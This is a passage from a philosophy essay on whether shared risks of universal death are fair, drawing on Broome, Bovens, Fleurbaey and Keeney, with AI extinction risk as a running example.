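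Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*, object that officials can rarely work out the correct weights. An arm matters more than a finger, but nobody knows how many times more. They conclude that fairness does not require proportional satisfaction, since it can't require something nearly impossible. They add that Broome rules out the methods that might have helped. Sharadin points out that this objection would also prevent an official from dividing grain, since the formula for shares uses the same strengths. He also replies that the formula needs only relative strengths, which we sometimes know. Two people who will both die without the medicine have equal claims, however strong those claims are. Where we don't know the relative strengths, he answers that measuring them is a precondition for following the rule,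 not part of it. This protects the theory from refutation but doesn't help an official who has to set the odds.

### When nobody gets anything

When nobody gets anything, shares are proportional to claims of any strength, so no one needs to measure the claims. If Ann has a claim of 2 and Ben has a claim of 1, an official can divide grain proportionally by giving Ann 8 bushels and Ben 4, or by giving them 4 and 2 and leaving the other half to rot. In general, the shares are proportional if Ann gets 2k bushels and Ben gets k, for some number k. Since k can be zero, giving them both nothing is also proportional, and it would still be proportional if their claims were 51 and 49 or 1,000 and 1.

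Broome accepted this. In the 1990 paper, which Piller quotes, he wrote that treatment is perfectly fair when all candidates with equal claims receive the same quantity, even if they receive very little "or indeed none at all".

Suppose that everyone alive has an equal claim to go on living, and that a catastrophe kills all 8 billion of them. Their claims are all equally unmet, so by Broome's standard the result is perfectly fair. The risk was perfectly fair beforehand too, since everyone had the same chance of surviving.

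Broome's theory may not cover this case. Hooker points out that Broome's later work separates fairness from side constraints, which are duties that prevail over any opposing reason, such as a duty not to kill someone for her organs. People can't comply with such a duty in proportion. If the duty not to kill is a side constraint, killing everyone is neither fair nor unfair under Broome's theory. Hooker, however, thinks that respecting side constraints is part of fairness. In his example, a doctor who takes your liver against your will and gives it to me treats you unfairly. By the same reasoning, someone who kills everybody treats each person unfairly, even though they all suffer the same fate.

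Unequal claims cause another difficulty. Suppose Ann's claim to life is twice as strong as Ben's, as some people might think if she is young and he is old. If both die, neither claim is satisfied at all, which is proportional. If both live, both claims are fully satisfied even though Ann's is twice as strong, so strictly speaking that outcome is not proportional. It would then be fairer for both to die than for both to live.

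*How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann 2024) describes a version of this problem with money. Romeo has 80 and owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio. Abram needs his money more, which makes his claim twice as strong. Repaying both debts in full would satisfy the two claims equally. To satisfy Abram's claim twice as fully, Romeo could pay Abram 20 and Benvolio 30, and keep the other 30 he owes Benvolio. Wintein and Heilmann call it absurd to shortchange Benvolio for the sake of proportion.

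Sharadin says that Broome's theory is meant for competing claims, where there isn't enough for everyone. That avoids the absurd result about survival. But Ann's and Ben's claims to life don't compete in Joint either. If the proportional rule doesn't apply when both of them live, it is hard to see why it should apply when both die, so this defence also removes the reason for calling their deaths perfectly fair. Piller, by contrast, applies the theory to cases in which an agent can satisfy either all of a group of equal claims or none of them, and finds the two options equally fair.

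### Whether levelling down refutes the theory

Levelling down means making some people worse off and nobody better off in order to make people equal. Throwing away the kidney is an example. Critics often treat a theory's approval of levelling down as a reason to reject the theory.

In Hooker's example, I have promised to pay Jack and Jill £50 each today. I have the money with me, but I burn it. I have treated them equally, so by Broome's standard I have treated them fairly. Hooker replies that this is only comparative fairness. I was not fair to either of them in the absolute sense, which depends on whether I gave each of them what I owed, whatever I did to the other. He concludes that fairness requires the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims, so it rules out paying everyone half when I could pay in full.

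Wintein and Heilmann build a theory around this idea. They distinguish two kinds of claim:

- An absolute claim is a claim to a whole amount regardless of who else has a claim, such as Abram's claim to the 20 that Romeo borrowed.
- A notional claim is a claim to a part, which depends on comparison with other claimants. Two partners who have produced something worth 20 each have a claim to a part of the 20 that reflects how much work they did.

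When the two aims conflict, their rule is to satisfy absolute claims as far as possible first, and then to achieve as much proportionality as that allows. A claim to life looks absolute, since how much of your life I should leave you doesn't depend on how many other people want to live. If so, an avoidable catastrophe that killed everyone would be unfair to each of them.

Broome also thought it wrong to burn the money. He held that people should satisfy claims and should satisfy them proportionally, and he used the word "fairness" only for the second requirement. Piller defends the distinction with the example of a lecturer who marks essays by rolling dice. All the students have a complaint, because the lecturer ignored their work. If he marks just one essay properly and it gets a poor mark, that student has a new complaint, since the others each had a chance of a lucky roll. We need a word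 for this second wrong, and "unfair" is a natural choice. Piller also tells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the 1968 student protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser supposedly said afterwards that beating innocent protesters was unjust but not unfair, because everyone got beaten.

So far the disagreement looks mostly verbal. Hooker and Broome agree that Jack can complain about losing his £50, and that he would have a further complaint if I had paid only Jill. They disagree about whether to call the first a complaint of unfairness.

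But one difference is substantive. On Broome's theory, equality gives an official some reason to throw the kidney away, even if saving a life outweighs it. Likewise, a rescuer who could save only half of humanity from certain death would have a reason of fairness to save nobody. It seems odd that there is any such reason, however weak, when acting on it would benefit no one. Broome answered that unfair treatment is bad for a person, whatever she feels about it. On that view, the people the rescuer left behind would suffer an extra harm if others survived. Hooker doubts this. He imagines two very similar lives, one of which has slightly more of everything good but also a small unfairness, and thinks that life would be better for you. His example shows that unfairness can't be much of a harm, though it might still be a very small one.

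*Constrained Fairness in Distribution* describes a case from the philosopher Gerard Vong that is harder for a purely comparative theory to handle. A good must go to one of four couples: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. If each couple has a 1/4 chance, A and D each have a 1/2 chance, because they belong to two couples, and the other four people each have a 1/4 chance. The only way to give all six the same chance is to give them no chance, so if fairness were only a matter of proportion, the fairest choice would be to let nobody have the good. Vong thinks it is fair to give the couples equal chances. He can hold this view because he thinks fairness depends partly on how many claims an official satisfies.

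None of this refutes Broome's theory. I think a refutation is too much to expect from examples about fairness, because he always allowed other values to outweigh fairness.

The perfect fairness of universal death therefore counts little in its favour. The person who caused it would still have broken her duty to each of the 8 billion people who had a claim to live. Broome's requirement to satisfy claims, unlike his requirement of fairness, allows us to add them up, so each further death makes the failure worse. Piller discusses cases where we can satisfy either all the claims or none. The two options are equally fair, but he thinks we clearly ought to satisfy all the claims.

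### Claims to fair treatment

The philosopher Patrick Tomlin has raised a different issue for Broome, which is whether people can have claims to fair treatment itself. If they can, a person might have a complaint about how someone made a decision, in addition to any complaint about what she lost.

Claims to fair treatment do not fit easily into Broome's theory. If fairness requires only that officials satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, an official who ignored everybody's claim to fair treatment would be treating them all fairly. We can avoid this contradiction only if a claim to fair treatment is absolute, in Wintein and Heilmann's sense. But if one claim of fairness is absolute, it is harder to maintain that fairness is purely comparative.

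Le Blevennec (2023) explains in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* that Vong similarly separates benefit claims from procedural claims. Handing over the good satisfies a benefit claim, while giving claimants appropriate chances of it satisfies their procedural claims. In his main example, sailors A and B fall overboard in a storm, and the ship has one buoy. B wins a fair draw, but before anyone throws the buoy, C and D fall in too. Vong takes Broome's theory to imply that A is excluded because he has already had his surrogate satisfaction, and that B, C and D draw again with equal chances. Over the two draws, A and B each have a chance of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while C and D each have 1/3 because they fell in later. Vong would instead hold a new draw giving all four a 1/4 chance, since losing a draw does not cancel A's claim to rescue.

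Broome objected that this ignores B's win. He suggested giving B a 1/2 chance in the second draw and C and D 1/4 each, which also brings everyone's overall chance to 1/4. Le Blevennec supports this amendment, because otherwise a sailor could win every draw but the last and still drown.

Vong's division matters for a shared gamble because it leaves people with a claim to life even after they have had an equal chance of keeping it. An equal chance also may not be enough to satisfy their procedural claims. The sailors have to accept less than certain rescue because there is only one buoy. In Joint, Ann's survival takes nothing from Ben, so scarcity can't explain why either of them should accept a chance of ½ when both could have been safe.

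### Unknown facts and drawn lotteries

Suppose an official tosses a coin and covers it before anyone sees how it landed. Before the toss, even the best available evidence would have left the result open. Now the coin shows either heads or tails, and "50%" describes only what people know. This difference matters little if the official tossed the coin to choose between Ann and Ben, but it matters more if there was never a draw. Suppose she decides to give the kidney to whichever patient has more freckles, before counting them. As far as she knows, each patient has a 50% probability of winning, but if Ben has fewer freckles, he was always going to lose. In the 1990 paper, Broome thought a candidate could complain if her winning was "never on the cards".

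In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders gives another reason to prefer a lottery that people set up on purpose. A "natural" lottery may be biased, and the bias can affect the result even if nobody knows about it.

The probability that a new AI system will kill everyone is largely like the coin under the cup. Training may already have made the system safe or dangerous before anyone can tell which, in which case a developer's estimate of 1% mostly reflects ignorance. Insofar as the system's design has already settled the matter, either everyone was going to survive or nobody was. Some real chance may remain, because the result also depends on what people do with the system later.

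This makes no difference to comparative fairness, since everyone's chances are still equal, but it weakens the defence that the victims at least had a good chance of survival. If the system was dangerous from the start, their high probability of survival reflected only people's ignorance of the danger. On Piller's reading of Broome, the defence was weak anyway, because a chance can make treatment fairer between people without satisfying any part of a person's claim to life.

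Ignorance also has a different role in the two cases. An official choosing between Ann and Ben should not look under the cup before assigning heads and tails, because her ignorance keeps her impartial. A developer has no such reason to avoid finding out whether a system is safe, because the answer would not favour one person over another and could save everyone.

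## How measures of fairness behave when everyone lives or dies together

Broome's rule makes universal death perfectly fair, but a critic might attribute that result to his idea of a claim. Economists and philosophers have devised numerical measures of fairness under risk that don't use claims. If those measures give the same result for a gamble in which everyone lives or dies together, the result doesn't depend on Broome's theory.

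### Three risky foods and a safe one

Bovens compares four prospects, including the food that either kills all three people who eat it or harms none of them. In this example, the three people are Ann, Ben and Carl, and the three states of the world are equally likely. A person's utility is 1 if she eats the raw food and stays healthy, 0 if it kills her, and 2/3 if she eats regulated food, which is safe but costs more.

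| Prospect | Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated risk | Ann | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Correlated risk | Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Correlated risk | Carl | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Anti-correlated risk | Ann | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Anti-correlated risk | Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Anti-correlated risk | Carl | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Focused risk | Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
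| Focused risk | Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Focused risk | Carl | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regulation | Ann | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Regulation | Ben | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Regulation | Carl | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With anti-correlated risk, exactly one of the three people dies, and it could be any of them. Bovens uses this kind of risk in place of independent risk because it raises the same moral questions and is easier to write down. Focused risk falls entirely on Ann, much as a contaminated food might kill mainly the elderly. The average expected utility is 2/3 in all four prospects, so a utilitarian is indifferent among them.

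Bovens measures an analyst's dislike of uneven numbers with a single formula: average their square roots, then square the result. For 16 and 4 this gives ((4 + 2)/2)² = 9, a little less than the ordinary average of 10. If 16 and 4 are the utilities of two people, 9 is the equally distributed equivalent. If they are two equally likely results for one person, 9 is her certainty equivalent. The analyst can express four different concerns by choosing which numbers to put into the formula:

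- **Unequal expectations:** each person's expected utility.
- **Unequal outcomes:** the utilities in each column. She then averages the results across states.
- **Individual risk:** the utilities in each row. She then averages the results across people.
- **Catastrophe:** the average utility in each column.

Under correlated risk, everyone's expected utility is 2/3. The formula leaves equal numbers unchanged, so the score for unequal expectations is also 2/3. For unequal outcomes, the column of 0s scores 0 and the two columns of 1s score 1 each, so the average is again 2/3. For individual risk, each row contains 0, 1 and 1. Their square roots average 2/3, and squaring that gives a score of 4/9. The column averages are also 0, 1 and 1, so the score for catastrophe is 4/9 too.

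| Concern | Correlated risk | Anti-correlated risk | Focused risk | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal expectations | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Unequal outcomes | 2/3 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Individual risk | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Catastrophe | 4/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The deadly food and the safe one rank equally on the two concerns about fairness between people, unequal expectations and unequal outcomes. If regulation became slightly more expensive and left everyone at 0.66, an analyst with only these two concerns would keep the deadly food on sale. An analyst who cared only about individual risk would keep regulating until the cost pushed everyone down to 4/9.

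This contrast doesn't depend on using square roots. Bovens allows other powers, which penalise unevenness more or less heavily. With cube roots, the scores of 4/9 fall to 8/27, or about 0.30, but the scores of 2/3 for correlated risk stay the same because there is no unevenness between people.

The scores of 4/9 for correlated risk do not depend on how Ann fares compared with Ben and Carl. If we delete both men from the table and leave Ann to eat the food alone, her row is still 0, 1 and 1, and the individual-risk and catastrophe scores are both still 4/9. So these two scores measure something that would be just as bad if Ann were the only person alive.

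### The same result for any shared gamble

Suppose n people face identical prospects. Each has utility u₁ in state 1, u₂ in state 2 and so on, and the m states have probabilities p₁ to pₘ. Every person's expected utility is

U = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₘuₘ

An ex ante egalitarian calculates each person's expected utility, then finds the equally distributed equivalent of those n numbers, which is the level that would be just as good if everyone had it. Here everyone's expected utility is U, so the equally distributed equivalent is also U.

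An ex post egalitarian can take the equally distributed equivalent of each column and average across states, weighting each state by its probability. Economists call the result the expected equally distributed equivalent. Everybody has u₁ in state 1, so the equivalent is u₁ in that state, u₂ in state 2, and so on. The weighted average is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₘuₘ, which again equals U.

Both measures therefore reduce to one person's expected utility, U, regardless of how much the evaluator dislikes inequality or how many people there are. The sum of square roots that fits Diamond's judgement equals n√U for n people. For a fixed population, it ranks shared gambles in the same order as U, because √U rises whenever U does.

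Suppose everyone alive has a utility of 1 and death counts as 0. A new AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of raising everyone's utility to x. Each person's expected utility is 0.99x, which is more than 1 when x is above about 1.0101. Both kinds of egalitarian would then approve of the gamble for a utility gain of just over 1% each. That may be much more than a 1% rise in income, since the utilities already reflect how a well-informed person would weigh such a gain against the risk of dying. Still, the egalitarians require no larger gain than one such person would require when deciding about her own life.

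Combining ex ante and ex post fairness in one measure doesn't change this. In *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) propose a measure that takes the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome and reduces it if people's expectations were unequal. With square roots at both steps, Loaded scores about 0.243, Split 0.25 and Joint 0.5. Split scores higher than Loaded because Ann and Ben had equal chances. Joint is penalized for neither unequal chances nor unequal outcomes, so its score is each person's chance of living. Bardier and colleagues adopt a principle they call consequentialism for equal risk, which holds that only the final results matter when everyone has the same prospect, because no issue of ex ante fairness arises.

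### Pareto for equal risk

The algebra shows what these measures imply but does not justify using them. In *Assessing risky social situations* (a 2009 working paper, published as a journal article in 2010), the economist Fleurbaey argued for the expected equally distributed equivalent by looking for a measure that avoids the main faults of the alternatives.

Utilitarians ignore how utility is distributed. Ex ante egalitarians give up state dominance, the principle that an option is better if its outcome is better in every possible state, as in the case of the deteriorating kidney. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse. The final distribution will be much worse either way, but nobody's expected utility falls, so an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless. Ex post egalitarians who add up the square roots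 of people's utilities in each state can overrule people's preferences about risk even when no inequality could result.

Fleurbaey requires Pareto for equal risk to rule out this last fault. This principle applies when everyone is equally well off in each state, though how well off they are may vary between states. In such cases, an option that gives everyone higher expected utility is better. The principle is much weaker than ordinary ex ante Pareto, which also covers gambles with winners and losers.

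His theorem combines this principle with state dominance and the rule that, when there is no risk, an option is better if it is better for everyone. The proof has three steps.

1. By the rule for riskless cases, every unequal outcome has an equally distributed equivalent. On the square-root measure, one death and two healthy survivors are as good as 4/9 for everyone.
2. By state dominance, we can replace each column with its equivalent. Anti-correlated risk becomes a table in which every entry is 4/9.
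3. Everyone now has the same row, so Pareto for equal risk tells us to rank the tables by one person's expected utility. That number is the expected equally distributed equivalent.

Fleurbaey derives the averaging across states entirely from Pareto for equal risk, without assuming that society should maximise the expected value of anything. The shared gamble is therefore the basic case in his theory, and he evaluates every other risk by converting it into one.

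He defends the principle by comparing a population with perfectly equal fates to a single person taking a risk. If that person would be right to accept the gamble, and everyone else is in exactly her position, there seems to be no one on whose behalf to refuse it. He expects some readers to want to avoid a catastrophe no matter what, but suspects that they are worrying about later generations, whom his table is supposed to include. If the table covered only people now alive, someone could accept Pareto for equal risk and still oppose gambling with extinction, but on behalf of people who would never be born rather than anyone now living.

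This reasoning doesn't require people to be exactly alike. Fleurbaey also describes measures that respect everyone's expected utility whenever people keep the same order, from worst off to best off, in every state. These measures give each position in the order a fixed weight, with the largest for the worst off. For example, Ann may be better off than Ben if both survive and level with him if both die, since a tie doesn't reverse their order. If such a gamble raises both their expected utilities, these measures rank it as an improvement, however strongly they weight the worse off.

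### People the gamble cannot touch

Including the dead creates a difficulty because their lifetime utility is already settled. In a table of everyone who has ever lived, the rows would no longer be identical, even if a catastrophe would kill everyone now alive.

Bovens's *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others* gives an example, based on an objection by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, in which the right choice depends on the utility of someone the choice doesn't affect. Ann can have a utility of 0.49 for certain or take an even chance of 0 or 1. On her own she should gamble, since the gamble's expected utility is 0.5. If there is also someone whose utility is 0.49 whatever Ann does, the square-root measure of unequal outcomes gives the gamble 0.4225 and the safe option 0.49, so Ann should take the safe option. If the other person's utility is 0 instead, the gamble scores 0.125 and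 the safe option 0.1225, so she should gamble. If past people are counted too, whether the living should gamble could therefore depend on how well people lived in the Middle Ages.

Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, consider a principle that would prevent this, which they call restricted independence of the sure. Under this principle, if the people taking a risk are perfectly equal to one another in every state, and everyone else faces no risk, the evaluator should judge the choice as if the whole society were taking the risk. They also think respect for people's own prospects remains compelling when equality is certain, even for someone who has given up ex ante Pareto in general.

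Given the other conditions that Fleurbaey and colleagues impose, an evaluator who cares about unequal outcomes must sometimes overrule people who share a risk equally, or let unaffected people influence the decision. An evaluator who does neither has to add up some function of each person's expected utility, even though Fleurbaey and colleagues allow the unfairness of a missed chance to be counted as part of the outcomes.

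Leaving the dead out of the table seems the natural solution, and Bovens supports it by distinguishing being unaffected from being uninvolved. An employee whose salary stays the same under a new pay policy is unaffected but still belongs in the comparison because she works at the company, whereas a stranger is uninvolved. Fleurbaey worries that dropping people as they die makes the evaluation depend on when someone carries it out. But the question here is whether people now living can complain of unfairness to one another, and the dead are uninvolved in that question.

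### Deciding as if with full information

Pareto for equal risk doesn't settle what to do when everyone favors a gamble that will produce winners and losers. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* that unanimous support isn't enough to justify such a gamble. One of their examples is a US task force that advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harm to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefit. But routine screening would have helped women with undetected cancer, who were going to be among the worst off.

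In a simplified version, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger named Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight (a utility of 0.8). A riskier medicine would give one child perfect sight (1) and leave the other with severely impaired sight (0.65), and each child is equally likely to get the better result. The table also includes a variation in which the risky medicine affects both children in the same way.

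| Medicine | Child | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Safe | Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky, opposite results | Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Risky, opposite results | Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |
| Risky, same result | Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Risky, same result | Bill | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |

Suppose each child has a guardian who cares only about that child. When one child will gain and the other will lose, both guardians want the risky medicine, because its expected value for each child is 0.825, compared with 0.8 for the safe one. But they want it only because neither knows whose child will lose. A fully informed guardian would object on Bill's behalf in state 1 and on Adam's in state 2. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa gives some priority to the worse off, so if she knew who would lose, she would choose 0.8 for both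 children over 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. She therefore already knows that she would choose the safe medicine whatever she learned. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, and so reject ex ante Pareto in this case.

The argument fails when both children get the same result. In state 1, both informed guardians would want the risky medicine, and in state 2 both would want the safe one. They would never disagree, so Teresa would not have to protect a loser's interests against a winner's. She also can't predict what she would choose with full information, because that depends on which state is real. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument implies nothing about perfectly correlated outcomes.

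With extinction, too, full information would bring everyone to the same view. Everyone would want to stop an AI system they knew would kill them all and go ahead with one they knew was safe and beneficial. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve make a supporting point that still applies, which is that Teresa can't justify a choice by citing the approval of uninformed guardians if she could easily have found out the truth. That point doesn't depend on any conflict between the children, so it also applies to a developer who cites public enthusiasm after skipping a safety test it could easily have run.

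### The prioritarian exception

Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anybody else is better off. An ex post prioritarian puts this into practice by transforming each person's utility in each state, for instance by taking its square root, and then adding up the results and averaging across states. This resembles the square-root measure of unequal outcomes, except that the prioritarian never squares the average again. For a shared gamble, the score per person is

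p₁√u₁ + p₂√u₂ + … + pₘ√uₘ

This is not one person's expected utility, and it can rank shared gambles differently.

Bovens sets out a case that shows the difference, devised by the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. Parents must choose between town and country before they know whether their child will be healthy or disabled. The two outcomes are equally likely. A disabled child would have a utility of 0.1 in town and 0 in the country, while a healthy child would have 0.8 in town and 1 in the country, so the child's expected utility is 0.45 in town and 0.5 in the country. If there are two children, they may turn out alike, or one may be healthy and the other disabled.

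| Measure | Town | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of each child | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Square-root measure of unequal outcomes, children alike | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Square-root measure of unequal outcomes, one healthy and one disabled | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Prioritarian score per child, in either case | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Otsuka and Voorhoeve would choose the country for an only child or for two children who will turn out alike. They would choose the town if one child will be healthy and the other disabled, because the disabled child could complain if the parents moved to the country for the sibling's benefit. Derek Parfit, who defended prioritarianism, would choose the town in every case. He thought a disabled child's interests matter more because of how badly off that child is, not because a sibling is better off, so whether the children's fates are correlated makes no moral difference.

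A prioritarian would likewise reject some gambles with extinction that everyone had reason to accept. Suppose a gamble carries a 1% chance of universal death, which counts as zero utility, and otherwise raises everyone's utility by the same proportion. Each person's expected utility rises if the gain is more than about 1.01%. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's utilities would need a gain of more than about 2.03%, because 0.99√x must be more than 1, where x is a person's utility in the good outcome divided by their utility without the gamble. This prioritarian would reject a gain of 1.5%, even though it raises everyone's expected utility. With tenth roots, which give much more priority to the badly off, the necessary gain is about 10.6%. With logarithms no gain is enough, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. That would rule out any risk of death, even from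 crossing a road, so anyone who measures death as zero has to choose a milder form of priority.

### Fairness or paternalism

The prioritarian's objection is not about fairness between people. The score per child is the same for an only child, for two children with the same fate and for two with opposite fates, so it can't depend on how one child fares compared with another. Parfit's own explanation, that the sibling is irrelevant, also suggests this.

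Bovens nevertheless thinks two disabled siblings could have a forceful complaint. They could tell their parents that the possible harm to them if they were disabled should have counted for more than the possible benefit if they were healthy. He asks why it should matter that they are comparing themselves with the healthy siblings they might have been rather than with a real one. The difference affects what kind of complaint they have. When a real sibling gains from the move, the parents have favoured one child's interests over another's. Two disabled siblings can say that their parents were reckless, but not that anyone else gained at their expense, because the parents took the chance for the sake of the same two children who lost by it.

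Fleurbaey worries that refusing the gamble is paternalistic. The utilities already reflect each person's attitude to risk, so a prioritarian who transforms them further is more cautious than the people themselves. Fleurbaey accepts that an evaluator may sometimes overrule people's preferences to prevent inequality, but doubts that this can justify overruling them when there is none to prevent.

Bovens is more sympathetic to caution on other people's behalf. He discusses a finding that doctors who give birth have fewer unplanned caesareans than other mothers. His charitable explanation is that obstetricians follow a fellow doctor's decision but, when they decide for other mothers, avoid risks those mothers might have taken themselves. He thinks a decent person finds it harder to lose a gamble with someone else's welfare than with her own. This moral idea doesn't depend on what motivates obstetricians,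 and he admits that the evidence doesn't favour his explanation of the finding. The difference disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, which suggests that money is the cause.

Bovens is also more willing to overrule people when suffering results from bad luck than when it results from their own choices. He has some sympathy for intensive breast cancer screening that most women would decline, but less for strict alcohol laws that most drinkers oppose, even though the same table could represent both policies. By that standard, extinction from AI is closer to cancer than to drinking, because almost nobody who might die from it can control whether it happens.

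A decision is also paternalistic only if it overrules somebody's wishes. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whom Bovens cites, suggests following other people's attitudes to risk when we know them and otherwise using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A taxi driver who decides not to jump the gap in the bridge, and doesn't ask his passengers first, is not being paternalistic. He would be if they had all asked him to jump and he refused for their own good. Similarly, an AI developer who turns down a gamble that might kill everyone is not being paternalistic unless all 8 billion people have asked for it.

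## A lottery for survival or one gamble for all

A regulator who dislikes a risky food can take it off the market. In some emergencies there is no safe option, and an official can only decide how people's deaths go together. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, give the example of a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper, whose code of honour requires him to go down with the boat, has two options:

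- He can draw lots for the two places. The winners are then certain to survive and the losers are certain to die.
- He can let all four board. The overcrowded lifeboat has a ½ chance of sinking and killing them all, and a ½ chance of saving them all.

If he draws lots, there are six possible pairs of losers. Each passenger belongs to three of those pairs, so everyone has a ½ chance of dying, the same as in the crowded lifeboat. The expected number of deaths is two either way.

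| | Lottery | Everyone boards |
|---|---|---|
| Each passenger's chance of death | ½ | ½ |
| Expected deaths | 2 | 2 |
| Possible death tolls | 2 | 0 or 4 |
| Chance that a second passenger dies, given that the first does | 1/3 | 1 |

Only the last two rows differ. The lottery is a larger version of Split, and the crowded lifeboat is a larger version of Joint.

### Three ways to choose

Gajdos and colleagues think a reasonable skipper could prefer either option or be indifferent. He might let everyone board because he thinks it more equitable for people to share a common fate. In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling described a case with the same structure, which Rheinberger and Treich (2016) quote in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If each takes a different aircraft, one of them will certainly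 die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, each still has a ¼ chance of dying but almost no chance of surviving to grieve for the others.

Alternatively, the skipper might draw lots because he is averse to catastrophe, preferring to avoid a small chance of very many deaths even when the expected number is the same. The US President and Vice President travel separately for a similar reason, since the country can replace one of them more easily than both. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich also discuss, compares a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths. The expected toll is the same, but Sunstein would give priority to preventing the first. He argues that losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population, would do society much more than a million times as much harm as losing 200.

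A skipper who counts only expected deaths will be indifferent. The other two attitudes can lead a skipper to choose against the interests of every passenger, though indifference may seem the least humane of the three. Suppose he favours common fates strongly enough to use the square-root measure of unequal outcomes. The lottery always leaves two people alive and two dead, so it scores ((1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4)² = ¼, while the crowded lifeboat's score equals its chance of staying afloat. He would therefore let everyone board even if the lifeboat had a 70% chance of sinking, although the lottery would raise each passenger's chance of survival from 30% to 50%.

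A skipper who is averse to catastrophe can make the opposite mistake. Suppose he treats the badness of an outcome as the square of the number of deaths. The lottery scores 2² = 4, and a lifeboat with a 30% chance of sinking scores 0.3 × 4² = 4.8, which is worse. He would draw lots, although each person would have a 70% chance of survival in the lifeboat and only 50% in the lottery.

The passengers may have good reasons to prefer one pattern of deaths. A mother might want to stay with her young child, or to be sure that one parent survives. Valuing her survival at 1 and her death at 0 would then leave out some of what she cares about, and the skipper should take her wishes into account. But if each passenger cares only about living and the odds are equal, none of them has a reason to prefer either option.

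Sunstein's reason for avoiding catastrophes also applies less directly to extinction than to disasters that leave survivors. If two thirds of a country died, the rest would have to live with grief and failing institutions, but extinction would leave nobody to suffer those effects. Many people now alive surely care whether anybody outlives them, but someone who prefers the lottery for that reason is not complaining that she is treated worse than the other passengers in the crowded lifeboat.

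### Keeney's conflict between equal risks and small disasters

The skipper can give everyone equal chances without risking all four lives. But when people's risks are independent, making them more equal always makes a large disaster more likely. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved a version of this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980).

Suppose Ann is certain to die and Ben is certain to live, so exactly one person dies. If each instead faces an independent risk of ½, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a ¼ chance that both die and a ¼ chance that neither does. In general, if two people face independent risks p₁ and p₂, both die with probability p₁p₂. When the risks sum to 1, this probability is 0 for risks of 1 and 0, 0.21 for 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.25 for two risks of ½. Equalizing the risks therefore makes it more likely that both die, so an official who wants equal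 risks will disagree with one who wants to avoid multiple deaths.

Keeney also concluded that anyone who assigns utilities to numbers of deaths and favours equal risks must be risk prone, which here means preferring a gamble on the number of deaths to its expected value. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the utilities of no deaths, one death and two deaths. Society prefers the equal risks to Ann's certain death only if

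¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

which simplifies to

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1)

So society must prefer a gamble with equal chances of two deaths and no deaths to the certainty of one death. In the sinking boat case, the same preference favours letting everyone board.

Broome (1982), in *Equity in Risk Bearing*, replied that utility functions of this kind are incompatible with valuing fairness, and that Keeney's conclusion about risk proneness is therefore invalid. In Diamond's coin-toss example, exactly one person dies whether a coin picks the victim or an official condemns Ann outright, so the function assigns u(1) to both options, even if the toss is fairer. If the function ranks two independent risks above Ann's certain death, that can only be because it favours a wider spread of death tolls, regardless of how Ann is treated compared with Ben.

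Broome's reply does not change Keeney's arithmetic. If two people face independent risks of ½, both die a quarter of the time. But the reply means that someone can want Ann and Ben to have equal chances without wanting to gamble with more lives. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Fishburn (1984) examined six conditions for a fair distribution of risk between two people and found a related difficulty, which is that the conditions are not all compatible. A regulator therefore cannot pursue "equity" as a single aim.

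### When one person's risk depends on another's

Drawing lots avoids Keeney's conflict by making the risks dependent, so that one person's death guarantees another's survival. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extend his analysis to dependent risks in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017 working paper, published in a journal in 2018). They call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected toll but is more spread out. For two people, this means that both are more likely to die together.

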